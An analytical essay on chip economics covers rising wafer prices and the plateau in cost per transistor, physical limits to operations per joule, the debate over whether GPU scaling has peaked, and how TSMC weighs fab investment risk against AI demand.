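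These figures leave out yield, the factor Handel Jones blamed. But even if every die had worked at 28 nanometres, a phone chip's yield would have to have fallen below 18 percent to cancel a 5.6-fold fall in cost. That is very unlikely, because Epoch AI gives a range of 40 to 70 percent even for dies about eight times as large. The 28-nanometre price is also uncertain, but at the $3,000 given by Live in the Future, the fall would still be more than threefold. So 28 nanometres was probably not the cheapest node for companies that buy in large volumes, though it may have been for small ones.

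The savings had become small by the early 2020s. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, estimated that N3E wafers cost about 35 percent more than N5 wafers. The densest logic gained 56 percent in density, so each transistor costs about 13 percent less. A typical chip, which also contains memory and analog circuits, gained only about 30 percent, so it costs 4 percent more. Patel and Ahmad called this the weakest improvement from any major node in more than 50 years.

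Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, found that the cost per transistor was nearly flat through N3E but rises at N2 and A16. His model, which covers a large AI die and includes yield, gives about $5.40 per billion transistors at N5 and about $11 at A16, within a range from the high single digits to the low teens. He was more confident of the direction than of the amounts. The cost rises partly because fabs are more expensive to build and chipmakers can reuse less of their old equipment. A16 isn't in volume production yet, so its figure is a forecast.

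Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, who had championed Moore's law for more than 40 years, reached a similar view. In October 2025 he wrote in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that the cost per unit area of wafer was rising faster than transistor density because manufacturing was getting more complex.

Density per dollar therefore most likely peaked in the first half of the 2020s, at or near N3E. If TrendForce's prices are right, N2 extends the peak by one node. Either way, this plateau has come well before 2030.

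### Why the estimates differ

TSMC doesn't comment on its prices, so analysts rely on leaks or models. They can also calculate an average price from its revenue and shipments. TrendForce put that average at $5,384 per 300 mm wafer in the fourth quarter of 2022 and $6,611 a year later. But the 23 percent rise came largely from the growing share of N3 wafers. The average can rise every year even if the price of each node stays the same.

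The price of a wafer also includes TSMC's profit, which has grown a lot. In its accounts for 2019, TSMC reported a gross margin of 46 percent, so production costs were $54 of every $100 in sales. In the second quarter of 2026, it reported a margin of 67.7 percent, which leaves about $32 for costs. A wafer with the same production cost would sell for two-thirds more at the newer margin. These margins are for the whole company, and individual nodes may differ. Still, a large part of the increase in wafer prices could come from strong demand and weak competition, and more fabs or stronger rivals could reverse that part.

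Prices are also rising on TSMC's existing nodes. Nikkei Asia reported increases of 5 to 10 percent from 2027, according to The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027*. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that chip designers now expect increases of 10 to more than 20 percent from TSMC and other manufacturers. An existing node's density is fixed, so unless its yield improves, the price per transistor rises by the same percentage as the wafer price.

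Analysts also use different density figures. TSMC announced that N5 would have 1.84 times the logic density of the node before it, but Patel and Ahmad reported that the actual gain was closer to 1.52 times. Dividing a wafer price by the announced density therefore gives a cost per transistor that is 17 percent too low.

Fixed costs also matter, especially for products with small production runs. *Economics in the 3D Era* (Scotten Jones, 2020) draws on a model in which a set of masks for a 7-nanometre chip cost $10.5 million in 2020. With that expense included, each wafer in a run of 100 cost 18 times as much as in a run of 100,000. At the 250-nanometre node, it cost only 42 percent more. The model's estimates of cost per transistor leave out masks, design and yield, so they are close to the best case for a large customer.

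Finally, newer transistors are faster or use less power, which the cost per transistor doesn't reflect. TSMC offers N2 with 30 percent less power than N3E at the same speed, or 15 percent more speed at the same power. Adjusted for speed, an N2 transistor is 9 to 16 percent cheaper than an N3 transistor at TrendForce's prices, but still 13 percent more expensive if N2 wafers cost 50 percent more than N3 wafers. Economists' price indexes for chips make similar adjustments, so they can show prices falling when the cost per transistor isn't. This adjustment is smaller than it once was, because gains in processor speed slowed sharply after 2000. Most of the wafer prices also aren't adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about a third between 2013 and 2024, so a transistor whose dollar price stayed the same became about a quarter cheaper in real terms.

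### Why AI companies still buy new nodes

Logic wafers are a small part of the cost of AI computing. Logic dies made up 13 to 14 percent of AI chip designers' spending on components in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. That spending was about $52 billion in 2025, so the logic dies cost about $7 billion. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about $196 billion in AI chip purchases that year, which makes logic less than 4 percent of the chips' price. Hutcheson estimates that semiconductors of all kinds make up about half the value of a data centre, so logic wafers for AI chips account for at most about 2 percent of it.

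If a new node makes logic 30 percent more expensive and the chip designer passes on only the extra cost, AI chips get about 1 percent more expensive. Nvidia might instead raise its prices enough to keep its gross margin, which would make its chips about 4 percent more expensive. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that margin at about 80 percent for the B200, which implies a price of about $32,000. For the higher price, the buyer gets logic that runs 15 percent faster or uses 30 percent less power. The power saving would let a data centre with a fixed electricity supply run up to 1.4 times as much logic.

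Bajarin argues that AI buyers now judge chips by output per watt and revenue per cluster rather than by the cost of a transistor. He thinks that without AI, the industry would have struggled to justify new nodes and might have paused. Buyers of cheaper chips are in a worse position. TechSpot reports that some Taiwanese designers would rather drop products than absorb the 2027 price increases. Scotten Jones heard that designers of data-centre chips want backside power delivery, while designers of phone chips consider it too expensive.

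Memory is a bigger problem than logic for the cost of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. The memory in a B200 costs about $2,900, roughly three times as much as the logic. The Stanford review found that the cost of storing a bit has fallen only modestly, because memory manufacturing has also become more expensive.

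### AI chips still improve per dollar

Since 2023, the performance that an average dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years, according to Epoch AI. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave this figure in November 2026. The estimate weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it and adjusts for inflation. It also multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each number, so that using shorter numbers does not by itself count as an improvement.

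Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The sales data cover just three years and one major change of chip generation, so they may overstate the long-term trend. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) cites an older Epoch AI estimate of about 30 percent a year over a longer period. But Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times the performance per dollar that its P100 gave in 2016, which also works out at nearly 50 percent a year.

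Cheaper transistors can't explain the jump with Blackwell, which belongs to the same 5-nanometre family as the H100. Yet a GB200 offers 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and a GB300 2.33 times. Three factors determine price-performance:

*performance per dollar = performance per transistor × transistors per dollar of silicon × silicon's share of the price*

The cost per transistor affects only the middle factor. Engineers raise the first factor by designing chips that do more arithmetic with the same transistors, and the last by putting more silicon into a chip without raising its price in proportion. For example, the H100 has one large logic die and Blackwell chips have two. The second die costs Nvidia roughly $440, which is very little compared with the chip's price of around $30,000, although the extra memory and packaging cost more.

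Lower profit margins have the same effect. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, and Amazon's Trainium2 offers 4.4 times. Epoch AI prices these chips at what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, which leaves out a margin like Nvidia's. If Nvidia's margin on a B200 fell from 80 to 50 percent, the price would drop from about $32,000 to $12,800, and buyers would get 2.5 times as much performance per dollar. That would be a one-time gain equal to a little over two years of growth at the recent rate.

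## How much less energy a computation can use

A data centre's power supply limits how many chips it can run, and cooling limits how fast each chip can work. The amount of computation possible within these limits depends on how many operations a chip does per joule, the energy a one-watt device uses in a second. Leading AI chips have improved on this measure by about 40 percent a year, and physics probably allows that to continue into the 2030s. But much of the recent gain came from using fewer bits to represent each number, which can't go much further, so progress will probably slow well before chips reach a physical limit.

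### Why shrinking used to save energy

A transistor's gate and the wire attached to it store a little electric charge. Each time the transistor switches, the chip moves that charge and turns its energy into heat:

*switching energy ≈ capacitance × voltage²*

Capacitance, the charge stored per volt, falls as parts get smaller. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the effect of reducing a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor. If both fall to 0.7 of their old value, the switching energy falls to about a third (0.7 for capacitance × 0.7² for voltage ≈ 0.34). Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as often, but the heat from each square millimetre stays about the same (0.34 × 2 × 1.4 ≈ 1). For three decades this "Dennard scaling" made chips faster and more efficient without making them hotter.

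It ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the supply voltage. A transistor turns on when its gate passes a threshold voltage. To run on a lower supply voltage without losing speed, it needs a lower threshold, which lets more current leak through when it is off. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, leakage rises tenfold for every 0.06 V drop in the threshold, however small the transistor is, so a 0.1 V drop multiplies leakage by about 46. Real transistors turn off less sharply, so they need a higher threshold than an ideal one to keep leakage equally low.

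*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage grew from 0.01 percent of switching power at the 1-micrometre node to about 10 percent at 100 nanometres. FinFETs later cut leakage by orders of magnitude, but they didn't remove the 0.06 V limit, and chips still run at about 0.7 V. One estimate puts the practical minimum at 0.5 V, with 0.2 V needed to control leakage and 0.3 V to drive enough current. Lowering the voltage to that minimum would halve the switching energy.

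At constant voltage, the same shrink cuts switching energy by only 30 percent, and heat per unit area rises by 40 percent even at the same clock speed. Chipmakers responded by holding clock speeds down and adding more cores. Operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and have doubled every 2.7 years since, according to the studies that Ho and colleagues cite.

### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

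Shrinking also helped transistors more than wires. A wire's capacitance depends mostly on its length, and capacitance per centimetre has stayed at about 2 picofarads in industry roadmaps since 2007. A chip with more transistors needs more wire to connect them, so wires use a growing share of the energy. They already accounted for about half of switching power in a 2004 study.

Ho and colleagues roughly estimate the energy a modern chip uses in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 0.15 pJ, sending one bit across the chip takes 0.6 pJ, and reading one bit from external memory takes about 5 pJ. Reading a 16-bit number from external memory therefore takes about 80 pJ, over 500 times as much as one arithmetic operation on it.

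Chips avoid most of this energy use by using each number many times after fetching it. That is easy in training, where the same model weights apply to a large batch of text, but harder when a chatbot writes a reply, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for every token (a word or part of one). Serving many users at once spreads the energy of reading the weights across them, but the chip still has to read the data for each user's conversation from memory separately.

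Memory already uses a lot of an AI chip's power. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists a memory speed of 8 terabytes per second for Nvidia's B200. At 5 pJ per bit, reading at that speed would take about 320 W, roughly a third of the chip's power draw.

### From Landauer's limit to a real chip

The lowest limit comes from thermodynamics. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ J. Switching a logic gate in today's chips takes at least 30,000 times as much energy.

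No conventional transistor could work reliably at Landauer's limit, because the energy barrier that holds a bit in place would be so low that random thermal motion could flip the bit about half the time. The error rate falls exponentially as the barrier rises. With a barrier of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, nearly 90 times Landauer's minimum, a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors and clock speed would have about one thermal error every nine days. Ho and colleagues allow for a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J per switch.

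They then add the energy needed to charge the wires, which is the capacitance per unit length times the wire length, the number of wires and the square of the voltage. The estimate is for 4-bit operations, which take the least energy of the formats that AI developers use:

| Input | Range for an ideal chip |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
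| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 pF per cm |
| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

The minimum of 30 switches comes from a bare 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors, and assumes a tenth of them switch at any moment. The maximum allows for control circuits and a larger share of transistors switching. Transistors and wires use about the same energy when every input is in the middle of its range, but the wires use over ten times as much as the transistors when every input is at its worst value, so wires are more likely to limit how far energy use can fall.

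Ho and colleagues drew random values from these ranges many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that an operation's energy grows with the square of the number of bits, which makes the estimate about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is a factor of five either way (one standard deviation), so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the limit is between 40 and 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

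Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the best AI chips double their efficiency about every two years. At 40 percent a year, a 207-fold gain takes 16 years. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate of the limit in 2038. The two-in-three range for that date is 2033 to 2043. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years instead, the central date would be 2043.

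The central estimate looks optimistic to me as an engineering target, because it requires transistors far smaller than any on the roadmaps.

 

The middle value for wire length in Ho and colleagues' model corresponds to a gate pitch of about 10 nm, while imec expects 42 nm for most of the 2030s. The model's middle voltage is about 0.25 V, half the practical minimum mentioned above. With a pitch of 38 nm, a supply of 0.5 V and the other ranges unchanged, the model allows a gain of only about 45-fold, which would take about 11 years at 40 percent a year. The model also counts only the wires inside the arithmetic units, so the energy needed to reach memory would reduce the gain further.

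Other kinds of hardware could get past these limits. The estimate excludes optical connections, analog computing and chips that do arithmetic inside memory. It also excludes reversible computing, which recovers the energy stored in a circuit instead of turning it into heat. Chip designers would have to substantially redesign their circuits to use it.

### Where the recent gains came from

New process nodes, better chip designs and shorter number formats have all raised efficiency. Comparing Nvidia's H100 with its B200 separates these effects unusually well, because both chips are made with processes from the same 5-nanometre family.

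The H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 700 W, or 1.4 trillion per joule. SemiAnalysis lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so that corresponds to about 2,250 trillion at 16 bits. At about 1,000 W, this is 2.25 trillion per joule, 1.6 times the H100's figure. The B200 can also use 4-bit numbers, while the H100's shortest floating-point format has 8 bits, which gives another factor of two:

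| Source of gain, H100 to B200 | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Process node | about 1× |
| Chip design | 1.6× |
| Shorter numbers (8 to 4 bits) | 2× |
| Total | 3.2× |

The design figure is what remains after subtracting the other factors, so it includes small improvements to the manufacturing process and any change in voltage. Shorter number formats account for 60 percent of the total reduction in energy, measured on a logarithmic scale.

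The previous step, from the A100 to the H100, relied more on manufacturing. Epoch AI puts the B200 at roughly three times the A100's computation per watt, which implies a gain of about 1.9 times for that step, excluding any gain from shorter number formats. The H100 moved from a 7-nanometre to a 5-nanometre process. If that saved 30 percent of the power, as TSMC promises for N2 over N3E, the new process would account for a little over half of the 1.9-fold gain.

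Of the ways to reduce the energy a computation uses, shortening number formats is the closest to running out. A simple multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so a 4-bit multiplier needs about a sixteenth of the circuitry of a 16-bit one. Shorter numbers also take less energy to move. But 4 bits can be halved only twice before reaching 1, and each halving leaves fewer values for representing a model's weights.

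Chip design has more room to save energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a multiplier needs. Designers can remove some of this overhead by sharing control circuits among more arithmetic units, but this is a one-time saving and makes the chip less flexible.

New nodes are the most repeatable source of efficiency gains, at least while manufacturers keep introducing them. A 30 percent power saving every three years raises efficiency by 13 percent a year. If each node saves only 11 percent, the average saving in switching energy that IRDS forecast, efficiency rises by 4 percent a year. Efficiency could therefore keep rising for decades after design and number formats stop helping, but at no more than a third of the recent rate.

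### Dettmers's argument and the replies

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods of running AI models with fewer bits, argued in December 2025 that this slowdown had arrived. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he wrote that GPUs had reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Later gains came from features that manufacturers could add only once, such as 16-bit numbers, circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, high-bandwidth memory, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expected further changes to increase speed only by using more memory, or to save memory only by reducing speed. Better ways of connecting chips within a rack would still help, but he thought these improvements would run out in 2026 or 2027.

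His underlying reason is the difficulty of moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but a larger memory has to be further from the arithmetic units, so it is slower. He argued that designers could easily put far more arithmetic units on a chip, but memory couldn't supply them with data fast enough.

He is right about number formats, on which he is an expert. His claim of a 2018 peak is harder to defend, because it disregards the features that produced most of the later gains in price-performance. Memory has also kept up better than he suggests. The H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 8-bit number, and the B200 about 560 in the time it takes to fetch one 4-bit number. He also lists improvements that each worked only once, but this doesn't show that engineers won't find another.

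Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied that current chips have a lot of unused capacity. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case that designing software and hardware together could improve performance by another order of magnitude. In the two researchers' January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), Fu added that existing models don't yet reflect what the newest hardware can do. Better software could delay a slowdown, but this gain is also limited, because a program that uses 20 percent of a chip's peak speed can become at most five times faster.

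A commenter on Dettmers's essay objected that it ignored analog hardware such as memristors, components that can store a number and compute with it in the same place. Such hardware would save much of the energy used to move data, and the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated does not apply to it.

### Gains from whole systems

Evidence from 2026 supports Fu's view that peak arithmetic speed is a very incomplete measure. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li of Epoch AI compared all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold up to a year earlier. Their combined peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity for agentic inference (running trained models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold. A unit of peak speed could therefore serve about 1.8 times as many agents as before.

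*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) presents Li's index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, an Nvidia GB300 has the capacity of eight H200s, although its advantage in peak speed is much smaller. These capacities are modelled, and in a test with the model Kimi K3 the GB300 reached about half of its predicted capacity.

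Measurements of complete systems show even larger differences. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system, a rack of 72 connected chips, serves 61,400 agents per megawatt, compared with 2,600 for the H200. Little of this 24-fold gain in energy efficiency comes from better manufacturing, since both chips belong to the 5-nanometre family. The benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, which replays real coding sessions and counts only agents that get responses fast enough. That rule could explain part of the gap if the older system has difficulty meeting the speed targets.

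SemiAnalysis found that a GB300 rack performed up to 65 times as well as H100s when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times as well when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers. These are best cases, but they suggest that switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers added only a factor of about 1.5 and that most of the gain came from the rest of the system.

Dettmers had expected gains of this kind, but he also expected them to run out quickly. Based on Epoch AI's model, iXBT reports that Nvidia's VR200 has about 2.2 times the inference capacity of a GB300, so the next gain looks smaller than the eightfold jump from the H200 to the GB300. It is still substantial, but it is measured per chip, and the gain per joule will be smaller if the VR200 draws more power than the GB300.

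### What a peak would do to electricity use

If operations per joule stopped rising, the electricity needed for computation would grow as fast as compute itself. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, if efficiency rises 40 percent a year, the power that new chips need grows 1.8-fold a year, or nearly sixfold in three years. If efficiency stayed flat, it would grow nearly sixteenfold over the same period.

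The effect on costs would be small at first. Ho and colleagues calculated that running a $30,000 H100 for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity. But if chips kept getting cheaper per unit of performance while efficiency stopped improving, electricity would make up a growing share of the total. At the recent rate of improvement in price-performance, electricity would cost as much as the chips after about six years, or about four if cooling and other equipment used as much power as the chips. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that this other equipment uses even more. Once electricity cost as much as the chips, cheaper chips could at most halve the cost of computing.

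Power supply could become a problem sooner than cost. Ostrovsky projects that US AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030, not far below the 120 GW that all of US industry used on average in 2025. Ostrovsky expects supply to keep up, because companies that can afford the chips can usually afford the power, and xAI built a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days. But the 100 GW projection extends a trend from a period when chips were becoming more efficient. If efficiency had stopped improving in 2026, providing the same compute in 2030 could take up to 380 GW.

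## How chipmakers decide whether to build a fab

If each chip improves more slowly, AI companies will want more chips, and chipmakers will have to build the fabs to make them. A chipmaker commits the money for a fab years before it knows how many wafers it will sell or at what price, and it can't recover much of that money if it guesses wrong. Whether fab spending levels off around 2030 depends on decisions companies will make soon, because most fabs that open in 2030 will be ones that boards approve in 2027 and 2028.

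### From approval to revenue

The tools in a new fab cost a few times as much as the shell, the building that houses them. Some companies build the shell early and order the tools only once they have customers, so they can still back out of the larger expense.

A new fab takes two to three years to build, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He expected TSMC's 2026 spending to add almost nothing to that year's output, a little to 2027's, and much more to 2028's and 2029's. Customers also need two or three years to design a product that makes full use of a new process, and another one or two to ramp up production. For a new node such as A14, developing the technology, building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co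 Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

Once production starts, the company spreads the cost of the tools over about five years in its accounts, recording a yearly charge called depreciation. It sells the wafers at whatever price customers will pay at the time. TSMC usually negotiates prices once a year, so its board approves a fab without knowing what the wafers will sell for four years later.

Each new node also requires a larger investment. TSMC told investors that adding capacity for 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more for N2 than for N3, and will cost even more for A14.

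### Why costs barely fall when demand does

A foundry, a company that makes chips for others to sell, has mostly fixed costs. The following inputs for a fab are illustrative, though the ratio of cost to capacity is close to that in a forecast by IBS, which estimated that a 2-nanometre fab making about 50,000 wafers a month would cost $28 billion.

| Illustrative input | Value |
|---|---|
| Shell and tools | $25 billion |
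| Capacity | 480,000 wafers a year |
| Price | $25,000 per wafer |
| Staff, maintenance, power and research | $3 billion a year |
| Materials | $2,500 per wafer |
| Depreciation | $5 billion a year for five years |

At full output, the fab costs $9.2 billion a year, or about $19,200 per wafer. If orders fall by 40 percent, the company saves only on materials, which cuts its total costs by 5 percent. Each wafer then costs about $30,300, which is $5,300 more than it sells for. The company goes from a yearly profit of $2.8 billion to a loss of $1.5 billion.

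A foundry's profits depend more on utilisation, the share of capacity in use, than on almost anything else it controls. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, said in January 2026 that price increases over the previous few years had only just covered inflation in the company's costs. He gave high utilisation as the first reason for its higher profits.

A fab becomes more profitable after five years, when depreciation ends. The example fab then costs $4.2 billion a year to run at full output, which leaves 65 percent of its revenue after those costs. This gives TSMC a strong incentive to keep older fabs in use, and it has been converting some of its 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre wafers.

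### A worked example

Yearly profits leave out the cost of waiting, since the chipmaker spends the money years before it earns any back. Net present value corrects for this by giving less weight to later payments:

*net present value = sum over all years t of (cash in − cash out) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ*

Here r is the yearly return that investors could get elsewhere for a similar risk, and 10 percent is a reasonable assumption. Suppose the company spends $5 billion immediately, $10 billion after one year and $10 billion after two. The fab runs at half capacity in year 3 and at full capacity from year 4 through year 9. It brings in $7.8 billion a year in cash at full output, but only $3.5 billion at 60 percent. The calculation leaves out depreciation because it isn't a cash payment. The example also ignores taxes and later upgrades.

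In the table, a customer prepays $8 billion after one year for wafers that it will collect in equal amounts from year 5 to year 9. If the customer doesn't take the wafers, the foundry keeps the money. In the 60 percent scenario, the customer takes none, which accounts for a third of the missing orders.

| Scenario | Net present value |
|---|---|
| Full utilisation | +$5.0 billion |
| Full utilisation, but production starts a year late | +$2.5 billion |
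| 60 percent utilisation from the third year of production | −$6.2 billion |
| 60 percent utilisation, and prices 15 percent lower | −$9.0 billion |
| 60 percent utilisation, with the prepayment | +$1.1 billion |
| Full utilisation, with the prepayment | +$8.1 billion |

A cautious board would refuse to build because of the scenario in which utilisation falls to 60 percent and there is no prepayment. A much smaller fall would still cause a loss, because the fab needs about 82 percent utilisation from its third year of production to break even.

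On average, the fab would still be worth building if the board thought the 60 percent scenario was less than 44 percent likely. But the average is a poor guide for a company with many fabs, because a glut would leave all of them underused at once. A company with ten such fabs would then lose $62 billion, about half of TSMC's revenue in 2025.

### Rock's law and the shrinking field

Rock's law, named after the venture capitalist Arthur Rock, is the rule of thumb that the cost of a leading fab doubles about every four years. Costs have risen more slowly than that since 2000. A leading fab cost around $3 billion in the early 2000s, so under the rule one would now cost nearly $200 billion. IBS estimated that a 3-nanometre fab cost about $20 billion and a 2-nanometre fab of the same capacity $28 billion, a 40 percent rise in roughly three years. At that rate, the cost doubles about every six years.

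Even this slower pace has driven most companies out. In the early 2000s, more than 20 companies could make chips at the leading node of the time, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can make them at today's. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, gave up on its 7-nanometre process in 2018, and the Taiwanese foundry UMC stopped pursuing leading-edge processes at about the same time. A small foundry has to spend nearly as much as a large one to develop a process, but it has fewer wafers to spread the cost over. If it arrives late, it also has to compete with a leader whose tools are already fully depreciated. Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy government backing, is trying to enter at 2 nanometres.

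### What gluts taught the industry

The surviving chipmakers have also seen companies suffer from building too much capacity. Worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, after the dot-com boom, and for part of that year TSMC used less than half its capacity. Memory makers have suffered more often, because their chips are nearly interchangeable and buyers choose the cheapest. Germany's Qimonda became insolvent in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, which left Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron with most of the memory market.

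Chipmakers expanded during the pandemic shortages of 2021, and the most recent glut followed when demand for phones and PCs collapsed in late 2022, just as OpenAI released ChatGPT. Micron lost nearly $6 billion in its 2023 financial year, and TSMC's revenue in dollars fell by about 9 percent. When TSMC set its budget for 2023, it had clear evidence of too much capacity but little sign of an AI boom.

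### TSMC's spending since 2021

TSMC's spending fell in both 2023 and 2024. The figures through 2026 come from TSMC's earnings calls, and the 2027 figure is the analysts' consensus.

| Year | Capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2021–22 | $33 billion a year on average |
| 2023 | about $30 billion |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion |
| 2026 | $60–64 billion (budget) |
| 2027 | $75 billion (forecast) |

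In January 2026 TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year. When an analyst asked whether the demand for AI was real, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, answered that he was "very nervous about it" too. If TSMC wasn't careful with the money, he said, "that will be a big disaster to TSMC for sure". He had spent three or four months questioning the cloud companies that buy AI chips, and they had shown him evidence that AI was helping their businesses. He had also checked their finances and found that the companies were "very rich".

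By July, TSMC had raised the budget to $60–64 billion. Wei gave stronger demand as the main reason and inflation in tool prices as the second, so part of the increase buys no extra capacity. Morningstar read the increase as a response to hyperscalers raising their own budgets for 2027. TSMC builds less than its customers ask for because, Wei said, every chief executive plans aggressively and their forecasts add up to a bigger market than is possible. He believed each customer was telling the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

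TSMC left its capital spending budget unchanged in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It had spent $40.64 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach even the bottom of its budget range, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the last quarter, 40 percent more than in the third. Some of the money may be spent in 2027 instead.

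TSMC hasn't said how much it will spend on capital projects in 2027. Huang has said only that the company will spend much more from 2026 to 2028 than the $101 billion it spent in the previous three years, and that he expects spending to keep rising with demand. Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion in 2027 and UBS expects $90 billion, both above the consensus, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. TSMC is building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, when four or five used to be normal.

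These sums are less risky than they look because they are a smaller share of TSMC's revenue than its capital spending was in 2021 and 2022. TSMC spent about half of its revenue on capital investment in those years and a third in 2025. If its sales grow by 44 percent in 2026, as it expects, that year's budget will be 34 to 36 percent of revenue. TSMC has also kept room to slow down. In July it promised another $100 billion for its Arizona site, bringing the total to $265 billion, but Wei declined to give a schedule because it depends on the market. He expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but isn't sure whether it will dip before then.

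### Does TSMC's caution hold AI back?

The analyst Ben Thompson argued in *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 article in his newsletter Stratechery, that TSMC has been too slow to invest and that other companies suffer for it. Hyperscalers sharply increased their spending after ChatGPT came out, but TSMC didn't, and because fabs take years to build, chips were short by 2025. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all told investors that they had more demand than they could serve. In Thompson's view, TSMC avoided the risk of empty fabs by leaving these companies at risk of losing revenue for lack of chips. That risk is harder to see because nobody goes bankrupt from it, but he thought the lost revenue could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

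He saw no use in begging TSMC to build more, because it had already declined the risk of doing so. TSMC would change its mind only if it feared losing customers to Samsung or Intel, and the rival's fabs would then add to TSMC's own. But Samsung and Intel need large customers before they can invest on that scale. Each buyer prefers to stay with TSMC, because moving a chip to a new process takes years and may result in a worse product.

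Thompson accepts that TSMC is behaving rationally, and the worked example supports him. If TSMC builds too little, it misses some sales but fills every fab and keeps its prices high. If it builds too much, it faces years of losses and weak prices while having to develop the next node. That would also hurt its customers, who all depend on TSMC for their next generation of chips.

Thompson probably attributes too much of the early shortage to a lack of fabs. In 2025 AI chips used nearly all the world's HBM and advanced packaging but few of its leading-edge wafers, so more logic fabs would have helped little. By January 2026 wafers were scarce too, and Wei said cloud companies had told him that TSMC's silicon was their bottleneck.

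Memory also casts doubt on the claim that competition would solve the problem. Three companies compete to make it, yet it was in short supply throughout 2026, and in July Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory maker's 86 percent gross margin. Competition adds capacity mainly when at least one company believes demand will last, and rivals that have just been through the same glut can all be cautious about building.

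TSMC's actions since January fit Thompson's view reasonably well. Wei said in July that TSMC considers the competition every time it plans capacity. In October he said he did not intend to "leave food on the table for others", according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). But demand rose over the same months, so it is hard to tell how much of the higher budget came from fear of rivals.

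TSMC may also be able to take more risk than it does. At $30,000 per wafer, a common estimate of the price for N2, the example fab would roughly break even at 60 percent utilisation. But a glut would probably push prices down, and if they fell by 15 percent, the fab would lose $3.3 billion.

### Who else could carry the risk

AI companies could insure TSMC against a glut quite cheaply. The example fab loses $6.2 billion if demand falls short, which is about 3 percent of what buyers spent on AI chips in 2025. A prepayment like the one in the example shifts most of that loss to the customer, who gets guaranteed supply in return.

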